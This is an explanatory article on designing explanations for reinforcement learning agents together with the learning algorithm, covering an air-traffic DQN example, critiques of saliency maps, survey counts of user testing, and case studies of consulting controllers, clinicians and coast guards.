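# Designing explanations for the users of reinforcement learning systems together with the learning algorithm

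## What it means to design an explanation with the algorithm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, drug dosing and air traffic. The resulting agents can be hard to work with because most compute their decisions with a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights, and nobody can read from the weights why the agent chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices.

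Whether an explanation is good depends on who needs it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) starts from that definition, with air traffic controllers ("ATCOs") as the intended users. In other cases the user may be a clinician, a developer looking for a fault, or a member of the public.

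Joint design means developing the explanation and the learning algorithm together, so that each constrains the other. Developers can instead train an agent first and look for an explanation afterwards. Joint design is easy to confuse with consulting users during development, which is a separate matter.

### How an agent learns

A small example contains all the parts of designing an explanation with the algorithm. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles on each side. The aircraft starts at the top centre (20, 39) and should leave at the bottom centre (20, 0). A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 nautical miles, centred at (20, 20), blocks the straight path between them.

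At each step the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation. Here the network receives the state as six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The agent then picks one of three actions: turn left by 5 degrees, hold the heading, or turn right by 5 degrees. The simulator moves the aircraft and returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. The reward is 0 for moving closer to the target, −2 for moving away, −50 for touching the edge of the grid, and −200 for entering the zone. Leaving at exactly the right spot gives a reward of 200, which shrinks the further the exit point is to the side of that spot. A flight ends at the target, at the edge, in the zone, or after 700 steps.

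The rule that says which action to take in each state is the policy. Learning means searching for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole flight, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 200 that is 100 steps ahead counts as about 73 now. A lower γ makes the agent give less weight to later rewards.

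To compare actions the agent needs an estimate of what each will lead to. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is its estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. Once the Q-values are good, the policy is simple: take the action with the highest one. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule for learning them, Q-learning:

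Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. So r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the same quantity as Q(s, a), better informed by one step of experience. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

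Suppose the agent rates a left turn at 50, makes the turn, receives a reward of 0, and reaches a state whose best action it rates at 60. With γ = 0.99, the fresh estimate is 59.4, which is 9.4 above the old Q-value. With α = 0.1, the Q-value rises to 50.94. Over many flights, updates like this spread the effect of the 200 penalty back from the edge of the zone to the turns that led there.

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) point out in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* that when a problem has few states and actions, the Q-values fit in a table, and a user can see why the agent prefers an action by looking at the row. An aircraft's position and heading vary too finely for a table, so Mehmeti and colleagues use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the six numbers and outputs three Q-values, one per action. Training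 adjusts the network's weights to reduce the square of the gap in the bracket. With two hidden layers of 128 units each, the network has close to 18,000 weights, and no single weight stands for an instruction such as "go round the zone on the left".

### What the saliency map shows a controller

The agent does its job on the sample flight that Mehmeti and colleagues present. The aircraft curves round the zone and reaches the target after about 315 steps. To explain the flight they compute a saliency map, a chart of how sensitive the network's output is to each input. At every step they take the highest of the three Q-values and calculate its gradient with respect to the state:

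saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

The gradient has one entry per input, which measures how fast the highest Q-value would change if that input shifted slightly while the other five stayed the same. Mehmeti and colleagues normalise the entries and draw them as bars.

The bars change during the flight. Until about step 140, the zone's coordinates and the target both matter. Between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft skirts the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates peak. After step 200, the target dominates. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to the goal.

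A controller could learn from the chart which inputs the Q-value responds to most at a given moment, which is useful mostly as a sanity check. This is less informative than it seems, because the gradient describes the highest Q-value and not the choice between actions. In an invented example, the agent rates a left turn at 60 and holding the heading at 59.5. If one unit less distance to the target raises both ratings by 4, distance gets a tall bar, even though the agent turns left either way. A one-degree change in heading might lower the first rating by 0.3 and raise the second by 0.3. Heading would then get a short bar, even though the change reverses the agent's decision.

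The bars for the zone are also doubtful because, in the environment that Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the zone never moves. The network never had to learn how to respond to a different zone, and it can avoid this one using only the aircraft's position. An input that never varies acts on the first layer exactly like a constant offset, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. The gradient for the zone's coordinates is therefore an extrapolation to airspace in which the agent has never flown, so the peak between steps 150 and 200 is weak evidence that the network attends to the zone.

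The chart also contains nothing about the future. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, objects that all methods of this kind may reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. A controller would presumably like to know on which side the aircraft will pass the zone and where it will rejoin its track. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), which is earlier than Saulières's survey of the same title, notes that the conclusions people draw from saliency maps are highly subjective, and that many papers look at the map first and then propose a story that fits. The shift from safety to goal may also be a story fitted to the chart afterwards.

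*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership that includes the air navigation service NATS. It describes a hypothetical near-future trial in which a reinforcement learning agent recommends instructions to a supervising controller. According to the study, the controller would need to know why the agent recommends this instruction for this aircraft, why now, and why a turn of this size. The six bars don't directly show any of this. Mehmeti and colleagues call their map preliminary and plan to add counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise.

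They report no test with controllers, so it is unknown whether the map would help a controller. The nearest evidence comes from a study of other agents, *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026). Hamm showed 26 people from industry and science three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps that mark which aircraft influenced a decision, and measured gains in understanding of 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task. The saliency maps point to other traffic, which controllers already think about, so the result does not carry over to bars for coordinates.

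### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

The saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is produced after training, from an agent that nobody designed to give explanations. Mehmeti and colleagues could have computed the same gradient for any DQN. Another common post-hoc method is to train a surrogate model, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network's choices, and show it to people. Its value depends on fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the agent computes or does. Milani and colleagues remark that even when the surrogate imitates the policy well, people are still reading an approximation of it.

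A built-in explanation depends on a choice about the learning algorithm that the developer makes before training starts. The surveys by Milani and colleagues and by Saulières call the simplest case "intrinsic": a policy that people can read because of its form, such as a short list of rules. Deproost and colleagues add a second kind of built-in explanation, in which the policy stays opaque but the algorithm is adapted to produce explanatory material as it learns.

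Reward decomposition is an example of an adapted algorithm. The designer splits the reward into parts that mean something to people, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part. For the no-fly-zone agent, the parts could be progress, the zone and the exit. Suppose a left turn scores −6 for progress, −2 for the zone and 150 for the exit, while holding the heading scores 0, −120 and 160. A controller could see that holding the heading is slightly better for progress and the exit but much worse for the zone. The ordinary DQN learns only the totals, 142 and 40. Anyone who wants the parts later has to recover them some other way, and for some explanations there is a proof that this is impossible.

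Users cannot tell from an explanation's form which kind it is. A decision tree may be the policy that the agent follows, or it may be a surrogate for a network that sometimes chooses different actions.

### Whether the users had any part in it

Neither definition mentions users. User involvement means consulting the intended users, or having them take part in the design, before the developers finalize the method, so testing a finished method on people does not count. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a study in which 15 participants traced the decisions of trained policies, but those participants had no influence on the form of the policies. Both built-in and post-hoc explanations have been designed with and without user involvement.

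The explanation for the no-fly-zone agent is post-hoc and involved no users. Roth and colleagues' *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) also involved no users, but its explanation is built into the algorithm. The algorithm grows a decision tree during learning, and the tree is the policy. The argument for this design is that a person can understand a reasonably small tree with labelled attributes without watching the agent run.

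*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a good medical example of a post-hoc explanation designed with users' input. The researchers built an interface for an existing agent that recommends treatment for sepsis, and revised it on the advice of intensive care physicians.

Clean examples of the fourth combination, built in with users involved, are harder to find. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) come close in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They used reinforcement learning to train tree policies for a cooking game in which a person and an agent make soup together. Between rounds, players could look at their partner's tree and edit it. In a study with 50 participants, trees that people could edit led to better teamwork than trees they could only read. However, players changed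 only the content of the tree, and the researchers decided that the policy should be a tree. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) goes further by letting laypeople's instructions change the structure of the policy during training, but its agent learns from demonstrations instead of reward.

#### Why a readable tree can fail

The claim that people find trees readable needs evidence from people. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that, without human experiments, it is unclear how far this claim is true for Roth and colleagues' algorithm.

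Laypeople can find even very small decision trees hard to understand. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, drew on interviews that did not concern reinforcement learning but included a tree with only two features and two layers. One participant found it "more like a program in process", and another thought it would be hard to pass on to family members because it was not in ordinary language. Participants also wanted to see their own case marked on its branch. This is easy to add, but a designer who considers the tree self-explanatory has no reason to think of it.

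People can also prefer an explanation that they understand less well. In the experiment in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people who saw a tree predicted the agent's actions more accurately than people who read a text, but they still preferred to use the text. People with more computing experience leaned more towards trees and programs. So for the same algorithm, a tree may be a fine choice for programmers, but nurses may not read it.

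#### How users can shape a post-hoc explanation

Sivaraman and colleagues worked with the AI Clinician, a well-known model that sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. They found that explanation methods made for reinforcement learning generally required either different training or an accurate model of how patients' conditions change, and neither requirement suited a model that already existed. So they charted which measurements had most often placed patients in a given state. In response to physicians' comments, they regrouped the measurements in the order clinicians normally report them.

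Consultation of this sort improves the display but cannot change the underlying model. The chart explains why the patient belongs to a group, but not why the model prefers a certain dose for that group. When 24 clinicians later used the system, they rated the recommendation as more useful with the chart than without it, but the way the model framed the problem still hindered them.

In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a DQN developed in TAPAS, a European air traffic project. The DQN relieves overcrowded sectors of airspace by delaying flights, and a surrogate tree explains each delay. Operational experts helped to set the requirements and refined them in several workshops. In the trials, operators nevertheless found that the tool gave them more detail than they could use, and they asked to see the effects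 by sector instead of by flight. The explanations were organized by flight, despite the experts' involvement, because the tree followed the structure of the algorithm, in which each flight is an agent that decides its own delay.

### The case for each order of work

The argument for early design is that choices made for training limit what anyone can explain afterwards, as happened with the flights in TAPAS. Examining an agent with its users can also uncover faults that only retraining will fix. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated courses of treatment with real ones so that clinicians could help revise a sepsis model, and found that the model predicted patients would go home while still on drugs to support their blood pressure. Fennedy and colleagues warn that many air traffic projects first involve controllers at the final validation, which may be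 too late. One argument for adding explanations later is that the agent people want explained often exists already. Building explanations in can also reduce performance. In the cooking game of Paleja and colleagues, opaque agents were easier to train and made better teammates than the trees. An early choice of policy form may also prove wrong, since *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that no single form offers the best balance of readability and performance across tasks. Finally, a controller, a developer and a regulator need different things from the same agent, and separate explanations can meet those needs without retraining it.

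## How often explanations are built in and tested with users

Several surveys have counted how often researchers build explanations into the learning algorithm and how often they test them with people. A minority of papers report such a test, ranging from 0.7 per cent in one survey to 38 per cent in another. The surveys also seem to disagree on whether built-in or post-hoc explanations are more common.

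### Tests with people in explainable reinforcement learning

Three surveys give counts specifically for explainable reinforcement learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) classified a small selection of methods. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) systematically reviewed papers using set search terms and inclusion rules. Saulières assembled the largest collection.

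| Survey | Papers or methods | Dates | Tested with people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | 13 | 2010–2020 | 5 | 38% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | 2017–2019 | 8 | 32% |
| Saulières | 238 | up to 2024 | 55 | 23% |

The falling share doesn't show that testing has become rarer. The first two samples are so small that a single paper shifts the result by 8 or 4 percentage points. The samples also overlap, since the two older surveys share four papers and Saulières began with the papers in twelve earlier surveys, including these two.

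Saulières deserves the most weight because the sample is about ten times as large as the next largest. Saulières combined the papers from the twelve surveys with relevant papers that these cite and the results of a Google Scholar search for words such as "explainable" and "transparent". Any paper that proposed or used a method for explaining agents was eligible, regardless of how often it had been cited. However, the twelve surveys do not include Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023), which reviewed 189 studies. The collection also lacks papers from 2025 and 2026, although the survey appeared in October 2026. It is unclear whether the missing papers would raise or lower the figure.

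The criterion is also lenient, since any user study of a paper's method meets it. A trial of a tool by three developers counts as much as a controlled experiment with 100 operators. So 23 per cent is a generous estimate of how often researchers found out whether an explanation works.

Wells and Bednarz searched four digital libraries for papers published since 2014 and got 520 results. Removing duplicates left 404, reading titles and abstracts left 69, and reading the full papers left 20. Many of the papers excluded in the last step mentioned reinforcement learning only in passing or used it to explain some other kind of AI. Wells and Bednarz added 5 papers from reference lists, for a total of 25. They report that 17 of these involved no test with users, which leaves 8, but their text names 9 that did, which would be 36 per cent of the total. One of the 25 was a purely conceptual framework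 with nothing to test.

The tests varied widely. One involved 3 experts, and another involved 191 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three papers did not make clear where the participants came from, how many there were, or whether they knew anything about machine learning.

Puiutta and Veith say their list is not exhaustive. They counted methods whose developers had evaluated satisfaction or usefulness for users. They mainly had non-experts in mind, so they might not have counted a test with programmers. Their text refers to thirteen methods, but their table contains fifteen different ones. With fifteen as the total, the share of methods with such an evaluation is 33 per cent.

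The surveys seem to disagree even on whether individual papers included a user test. Fukuchi and colleagues built an agent that announces what it is about to do, using words from the instructions people gave it during training. Puiutta and Veith count this among their five tested methods, but Wells and Bednarz, who reviewed the same paper, do not name it among those with a user test.

After these corrections, probably between a fifth and two-fifths of the papers report any test with people. This fits the complaint in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) that researchers in the field routinely leave humans out of their evaluations. Gyevnar and Towers add that tests with people often record only their opinions.

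### Why 0.7 per cent is not a clean rate

For explainable AI as a whole, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrive at a far lower figure. They worked with a professional librarian for three months on searches of Scopus, a large database of publications that also covers preprints. They narrowed the papers down in four steps:

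1. They found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contains "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning".
2. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also has a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".
3. They removed 16 papers that were off topic, such as philosophical arguments and reviews of the field, which left 237.
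4. Three people scored each remaining paper, and found that 128 had tested the method with humans.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7 per cent. This counts all 18,001 papers that dropped out at the second step as untested because their titles and abstracts lack a certain phrase, but nobody checked those papers.

The list of phrases omits the word "study", which is a serious gap. The search would exclude a paper whose abstract reads "In a user study with 120 participants, our explanations improved predictions", but would keep it if the abstract said "user evaluation" instead. "User study" is the ordinary name for such an experiment, and Saulières uses it, as do Wells and Bednarz. The search probably misses "user testing" as well, since it includes "test" without the wildcard needed to match longer forms. It could also miss papers whose abstracts describe the participants by profession ("24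 clinicians rated...") or that mention the experiment only in the body.

The share is much higher among the papers that people read. Suh and colleagues give it as 54 per cent in one place and 56 per cent in another, and 128 of 237 papers is 54.0 per cent. This figure can't represent the whole field either, because a paper whose abstract mentions user evaluation is more likely than most to contain one.

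Other reviews suggest that the filter missed a lot. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated a method with users. That is almost thirty times 0.7 per cent. Leading conferences are not typical of everything in Scopus, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and included 82 user studies. That is nearly two-thirds of Suh and colleagues' total, although the review covered only health care and had stricter rules. For example, it excluded 19 papers in which a person had secretly played the part of the AI, and 18 in which the participants lacked relevant knowledge.

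Their numbers also give a rough estimate for other areas. They excluded 967 papers that had passed the same first screening as the medical ones but were not about health care. Of 274 medical papers, 82 contained a suitable user study. If the 967 had yielded studies at the same rate, there would be about 290 more, for a total of roughly 370, or 2 per cent of 18,254. The comparison is loose, since the two searches covered different databases, and the stricter rules lower the estimate.

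*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024), a smaller review, supports the same conclusion. It analysed 73 papers with user evaluations from various domains. According to Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, it left out systems that make predictions about images, so it also covers only part of the field.

Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would have human tests. That is true, but their method does not rule out a larger error. The denominator may also be too large, because some of the 18,254 papers use explanations to make scientific discoveries, and Suh and colleagues accept that those papers probably need no user test. They think there are few such papers but have not counted them.

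The safest reading of their result is that at least 128 papers tested an explanation on people. It is still very plausible that most papers do not, because surveys whose authors read every paper also support that claim. Some of the 128 tests were poor. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they found the method explainable.

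### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

The surveys seem to disagree on how often explanations are built in. In Puiutta and Veith's table, 12 of the 15 methods are post-hoc and 3 are intrinsic (readable policies). They suggest that simplifying an existing complex model is easier than building a simple one. Saulières, by contrast, reports 54 directly readable policies and 34 surrogate models (the entries in the surrogate list add up to 35).

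The dates in Saulières's list suggest that readable policies already outnumbered surrogates when Puiutta and Veith wrote, rather than pulling ahead after 2020. Of the 54 readable policies, 20 are hierarchical, meaning they split a task into subtasks, and Saulières notes that 8 of these come from work that was not about explainability. Without those 8, the list has 27 readable policies and 20 surrogates from papers up to 2020, and 19 readable policies and 15 surrogates from later papers.

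The surveys differ mainly because they compare different things. Saulières's 54 and 34 both come from a single category, papers that give the user a readable policy, and surrogates are the only post-hoc methods in it. Saliency maps, summaries of an agent's behaviour and visual tools for inspecting a network are mostly post-hoc too, but they are in other categories. Puiutta and Veith put everything that is not intrinsic under "post-hoc". The 46 readable policies left after excluding the 8 make up about 19 per cent of all 238 papers, which is close to Puiutta and Veith's 3 out of 15. So readable policies can outnumber surrogates even when post-hoc explanations as a whole outnumber readable policies.

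The surveys also classify some methods differently. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), developed by Verma and colleagues, first trains an ordinary neural network. It then searches among programs that fit a template for one that behaves as much like the network as possible. In their experiments, the program steers a simulated racing car. Puiutta and Veith call PIRL intrinsic, presumably because the program that drives the car is readable. Saulières calls it a surrogate, presumably because the program imitates a network, and both labels are reasonable.

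Neither survey uses "built-in" in the wider sense that includes adapted learning algorithms. Three methods on Puiutta and Veith's post-hoc list would be built-in under that definition. One is reward decomposition. Another, by Madumal and colleagues, answers "why" and "why not" questions with a causal model, whose equations the developer fits while the agent trains. The third is Fukuchi and colleagues' agent, which qualifies because it can only reuse instructions that people gave it during training. Reclassifying these three gives 6 built-in methods and 9 post-hoc ones, or 5 and 10 if PIRL is counted as a surrogate.

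The same ambiguity affects a criticism by Wells and Bednarz. They write that the papers in their review augment or accompany existing algorithms, and they call for new algorithms designed with explainability in mind. But their sample already contained some steps in that direction. In one paper, the agent learned to play Atari games with an added network module that picks out important regions of the screen. In another, a planner that works with human-readable symbols chose what the agent learned next. Both modify existing algorithms, as Wells and Bednarz say, but the developers had to make the changes before training.

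None of these surveys gives a total for built-in explanations in the wider sense. In Saulières's collection the share must be above 19 per cent, because that figure counts only readable policies and excludes reward decomposition and similar methods. It is hard to say how far above without going through the papers again.

#### Are built-in explanations tested more often?

The surveys do not break down their user studies by type of explanation, but Puiutta and Veith's list is short enough to do this by hand. In this tiny sample, all five methods evaluated with users are ones that they call post-hoc, and none of the three intrinsic methods, which rely on a readable policy, had a user evaluation. Three of the five evaluated methods (reward decomposition, the causal model and the self-announcing agent) are nevertheless "built-in" in the wider sense, because the agent learns or stores something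 extra.

Five papers are too few to prove the pattern, but there is a plausible reason for it. Suh and colleagues list the reasons papers in their sample had no human test, including the claim that a method explainable by design doesn't need one. PIRL seems to be an example. Verma and colleagues describe its output as human-readable source code, but Wells and Bednarz note that nobody had yet tested how well users understand that output or whether it helps them find faults.

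A readable form is a bad reason to skip testing a policy with users. In the interviews for *EUCA*, some laypeople struggled with a two-layer decision tree, and a program that controls a racing car is unlikely to be easier to read. Saulières chose the 54 readable policies by their form, so it is unknown how many their intended users can read.

### What the surveys leave out

All these surveys draw only on papers about explainability. They leave out, for example, a paper that trains an agent to set insulin doses but never tries to explain it. Their counts therefore don't measure how common explanations are in reinforcement learning generally, and the true share is presumably much lower than a reader of this literature would think.

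No review appears to have counted how often explanations are built in and tested with users. Health care is a likely place to look, since clinicians often ask for reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies of personalized treatment and name lack of transparency as a major obstacle. The items they list recording for each study include its algorithm, medical specialty, application and outcomes, but not explainability. No such count is known for energy or robotics either, though reviewers in those fields may have recorded it as a side issue.

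Reviews of other kinds of machine learning in medicine show that it is feasible to count how many studies use explanation methods. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 61 of 121 studies (50 per cent) used at least one. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, the share was 18.8 per cent. The shares differ so much between these two branches of medicine that neither can be used as an estimate for reinforcement learning.

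The share found in the palliative care review also depends on what counts as explainability. Another 11 studies used models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, but did not present this as explainability. Including them raises the share from 50 to 60 per cent. A count for reinforcement learning would have the same problem with small agents whose Q-values fit in a table, because their developers may never use the word "explainable".

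There also seems to be no count of how often teams ask the intended users what they need before choosing a method and training the agent. Moll and Dorsch (2025) come closest in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*. They cover literature from 2017 to 2025 and distinguish explanations that state the agent's reasons from displays that leave users to infer them. They also look at how researchers evaluate both kinds, and find that studies rarely measure whether people's decisions improve. That finding applies only to tests of explanations that already exist.

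A count of user studies is a poor measure of how often users are involved in development. Suh and colleagues found a small number of papers whose developers built a model with the help of domain experts but never formally evaluated it, so none of these papers adds to the count. The experiment in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* counts as a user study, but users had no part in developing the method.

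Some papers test explanations with the same people who helped to design them, and those people may not be reliable judges. DQNViz is a visual tool for studying how a deep Q-network learns to play the Atari game Breakout. Wells and Bednarz report that its only testers were three deep learning experts who had helped to design it. Suh and colleagues point to earlier research in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood explanation methods they had helped to create.

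## Finding out what users need before training

Consulting users before training is most useful when their answers can still change the algorithm. A team that learns early that air traffic controllers want to see an aircraft's planned route can build an agent that plans routes.

Evidence on consulting users early is patchy. The two cases that involved operators most closely, one with coast guards and one with air traffic controllers, did not use reinforcement learning, so applying their lessons to learned agents requires some inference.

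### How researchers gather needs

*Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that involved coast guards in design from the start. Researchers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory visited the command centre in Boston several times and worked with its watchstanders, who answer distress calls and coordinate rescues. The researchers wrote new research questions after each visit.

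The researchers began with interviews and observation. Observation can reveal habits that people tend not to mention in interviews. No real search-and-rescue case came in, so they watched the team respond to a simulated one.

At a workshop afterward, everyone wrote down at least ten ideas for using AI or automation in future rescues. The group sorted the ideas by topic, and the watchstanders voted for the topic that interested them most and the one they thought would help the Coast Guard most. Data entry won the vote. Another idea was to recommend which boats or aircraft to launch, which is closer to what a reinforcement learning researcher might have proposed. Consulting the watchstanders therefore settled what the AI should do before anyone asked how to explain it.

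For each data-entry idea, the researchers asked what data it would need, how someone could check the result, and what legal or ethical problems it might cause. Three groups of watchstanders then drew storyboards, which are short picture sequences, of three possible tools. Each group drew one version in which the AI did well and one in which it did badly. Drawing the second version is an easy way to find out what an explanation has to contain, since it makes people think about how they would notice a mistake. The watchstanders worried about callers' privacy, liability, the safety of AI in life-or-death situations, and spending extra time correcting the AI's text.

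Finally, the researchers made mock-ups with no working AI behind them. In one, the software has mistranscribed "no oars" as "no, ours" and underlines the words as uncertain. Another highlights the parts of a call that a generated summary is based on. Watchstanders liked being able to check the source, but they suggested hiding the live transcript during a call because it could distract or bias them. People might not think of that in an interview without seeing the screen first.

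The feedback was very positive, but a mock-up shows users only the mistakes that its designers put in. Haque and colleagues don't report how many watchstanders took part, and they left tests with working software for later.

### From a need to a requirement on the algorithm

Even these mock-ups imply requirements for the software behind them. To underline doubtful words, the transcription model has to output a confidence level for each word. To highlight sources, the summarizer has to record which passages it used. In general, a designer has to work out what would answer the user's question, what information the software needs to give that answer, and when in development that information becomes available.

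The same need can be easy to meet with one algorithm and impossible with another. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, a preliminary study from Project Bluebird. After discussions with controllers, they decided to display the agent's plan for any selected aircraft, along with the relevant aircraft, meaning the other traffic that limits what the selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. Controllers already think in terms of plans and relevant aircraft.

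They tried the displays with two agents, neither of which had learned its behaviour. Hawk follows rules and chooses only the next clearance, an instruction to change height or heading. It has no plan to display, so controllers had to judge from a list of recent clearances whether it was acting as if it had one. Falcon computes complete plans for several aircraft together, so the display only had to draw them. Falcon also identifies relevant aircraft while calculating these plans.

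Like Hawk, a deep Q-network such as the no-fly-zone agent chooses one action at a time and stores no route, so the request "show me the plan" has to be addressed during development. Either the agent has to learn to predict where its actions lead, or the developers need a simulator good enough to run the policy forward.

Procter and colleagues then held think-aloud sessions, in which controllers commented as they watched the agents direct simulated traffic. In one session, Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. One controller called the 12-knot difference in speed "basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. The display let the controllers see that Hawk was too cautious and why.

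The developers can fix this in a rule-based agent by editing a rule. A learned agent would probably need retraining, so it makes sense to hold such sessions with an early prototype.

Even with the displays, controllers could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. They saw the value of Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", much as the operators in the TAPAS project got more detail than they could use. So when users ask for a plan, designers still have to find out how much of it to show.

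The controllers also criticised how the agents controlled the aircraft. They became more negative about an agent when it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that even a transparent and safe agent may not earn trust if it falls short of professional standards.

The study shows that controllers could find faults in an agent using displays they had helped choose. It does not compare these displays with ones that researchers chose alone, so it is unknown whether the consultation made them better. It also does not give the number of controllers.

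### Asking the people who will use the explanation

Developers are intended users too, and they are easy for researchers to reach. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten reinforcement learning practitioners who often used explanation methods. The practitioners' work covered recommender systems, game AI, wind farms, autonomous driving and research. Each interview lasted 30 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts separately before agreeing on the findings.

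The practitioners wanted explanations to find abnormal decisions, to understand an algorithm's limitations, and to help end users trust the agent to the right degree. Some already used explanations when designing the algorithm. One worked on a self-driving vehicle that kept hitting other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that it treated a roundabout as an intersection whose traffic lights it could not find, so the team designed a separate module for roundabouts. Another saw from a saliency map that an agent playing StarCraft II was focusing on useless background information, suspected a misleading reward, and changed the algorithm, which worked.

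The practitioners also had complaints, which Wu and colleagues group into four pitfalls:

- Simplism: a simple surrogate model repeats what the agent did and leaves out the reasoning.
- Parochialism: the method works in some situations but fails in new ones.
- Subjectivism: the explanation reflects how people interpret the agent, for example because it was learned from human annotations, and may not match the agent's behaviour.
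- Formalism: the explanation is so mathematical or abstract that it takes great effort to understand.

Wu and colleagues turned these complaints into requirements for a new system, LangXRL. To avoid simplism and subjectivism, it examines the original agent and calculates how a decision would change if the agent had not observed a certain object. To avoid formalism, it puts the result into ordinary language. In a study with 14 people, the 7 developers found 20.9 per cent more abnormal behaviours and limitations with LangXRL than with a baseline method. The study compared two complete systems, so it does not show how much the interviews contributed.

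The interviews are weaker evidence about what end users need, because all ten people interviewed were practitioners. One of them said, very plausibly, that if a self-driving car keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses, the driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that a collision is impossible or has failed to take the pedestrian into account.

PolicyExplainer, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues present in *Why?* (2022), has the same weakness. It is a visual tool for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning, and one of its demonstrations uses an agent that recommends drugs for HIV patients. The team drew the requirements from published papers and from three reinforcement learning researchers, who filled in a survey and exchanged long emails with them. Each researcher had at least four years' experience of research on explaining AI to non-experts, but no clinicians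 took part at this stage.

The researchers' answers led to four requirements. Users should get an overview of the policy, be able to inspect individual states, be able to ask questions, and be able to choose which explanations to see so that they don't get too many. PolicyExplainer answers three questions with a surrogate decision tree, which agrees with the policy in at least 99 per cent of cases:

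- "Why this action?" The tool follows the tree's branches for the patient's state and lists the conditions it meets on the way.
- "Why not another action?" It finds the most similar state in which the agent would choose the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
- "When does the agent take this action?" It shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines saw the tool only when it was ready for evaluation. They found it easy to use, but some of their suggestions concerned the agent. One asked whether it could adapt to a physician's response, and another wanted confidence values instead of Q-values.

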